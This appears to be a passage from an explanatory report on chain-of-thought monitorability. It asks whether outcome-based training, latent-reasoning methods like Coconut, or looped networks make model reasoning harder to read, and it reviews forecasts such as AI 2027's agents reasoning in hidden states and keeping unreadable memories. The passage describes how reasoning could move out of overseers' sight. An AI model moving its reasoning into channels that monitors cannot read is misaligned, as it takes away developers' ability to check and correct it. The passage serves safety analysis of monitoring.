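The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero became hard to read after outcome-based training, although the model's opaque depth did not change. Coconut was trained to imitate written solutions, without reinforcement learning, and did much of its reasoning in hidden states. Developers can also train an ordinary transformer to do in one forward pass what previously took several written steps. That raises no-CoT capability, as distillation in Christiano's plan would, but leaves NLS depth unchanged.

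Reinforcement learning and Coconut's training also change intermediate steps differently. Reinforcement learning makes a whole token more or less likely, because choosing a token is a discrete choice, and the token usually keeps roughly the meaning that pretraining gave it. Coconut's training can adjust every number in a hidden state in whichever direction helps the next pass, and nothing requires the result to correspond to a word. This is why Redwood's rule excludes outputs optimised in this second way but allows reinforcement learning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, however, warn that reasoning training could make text less interpretable if developers scale it up much further.

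The causes can also reinforce each other. Imagine four copies of a model, with and without looping and with and without heavy outcome-based training, and suppose their monitorability scores came out like this:

| | Without outcome-based training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Looped network | 0.75 | 0.55 |

In this invented case, each change alone causes a decline of 0.05, but together they cause a decline of 0.25, perhaps because training has taught the network to use its extra depth. Someone who compared only the first and last models could attribute the whole decline to either change. Anyone outside OpenAI who compares Sol with Astra is in roughly the same position.

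OpenAI is better placed to separate them. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. If the monitorability score falls between two stages of training on the same architecture, looping alone can't explain the drop. Publishing those scores with the depth would answer much of the question about Astra.

A looped design leaves room for reasoning inside the network before outcome-based training begins, so Habryka's forecast could come true partly through engineering. This also weakens Roger's argument that training would have trouble developing a private channel, since engineers can build the channel themselves.

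### Forecasts of a switch away from text

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fictional company whose agents begin, in March 2027, to pass hidden states back through the network and to keep memories that people can't read. The main argument for this change is that hidden states can carry more information than tokens. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each could in principle carry 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much.

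However, a model may not use all the capacity it has. DiffusionGemma had a wide channel between revisions, but it performed just as well when researchers reduced that channel to a few candidate tokens per position. This shows that a wider channel need not contain much extra reasoning. It is weak evidence about the systems in the scenario, though, because DiffusionGemma had not gone through the kind of training that might teach a model to use more of the channel.

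Rauno Arike, an AI safety researcher, collected arguments on both sides in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025). Arguments for a transition include that text discards information and that developers spend a growing share of computation after pretraining. Arguments against it include that habits learned from human language are strong and that discrete tokens may help a model by removing small errors before they accumulate. Readable reasoning also helps developers when something goes wrong, as Anthropic's engineers found with their research system.

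Training time matters too. In ordinary pretraining, the correct text is already known, so a network can learn to predict every token of a 1,000-token passage in one parallel pass. If each position needs a hidden state from the end of the previous one, the network has to process them in order, which can take 1,000 passes. Looping avoids most of this delay because the network can run each round on all positions at once. Four rounds take about four times as long as one, whatever the passage's length. According to Hashim, looping also gets more performance from a smaller and cheaper model. Developers who want some hidden reasoning therefore have good reason to try looped models before anything like Coconut, and the report about Astra, if accurate, is consistent with that order.

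Roger has proposed a definition that makes the forecast easier to check. A system has a *text bottleneck* if information must pass through discrete symbols that people can mostly understand, such as words, at least once every 100,000 or so serial operations. He also opened a prediction market on whether the leading systems would keep this property. The threshold allows a lot of computation without readable output. A 100-layer model that performs five large operations per layer does 500 in one forward pass, so it would need the equivalent of 200 passes without readable output to reach 100,000.

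By that standard, a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 would almost certainly still have a text bottleneck, whether or not it used loops. A trader could expect looped models to become common and still bet on text. Roger's definition is useful for detecting a change as large as the one in *AI 2027*, but it would not capture a decline in monitorability like the one OpenAI measured in Astra.
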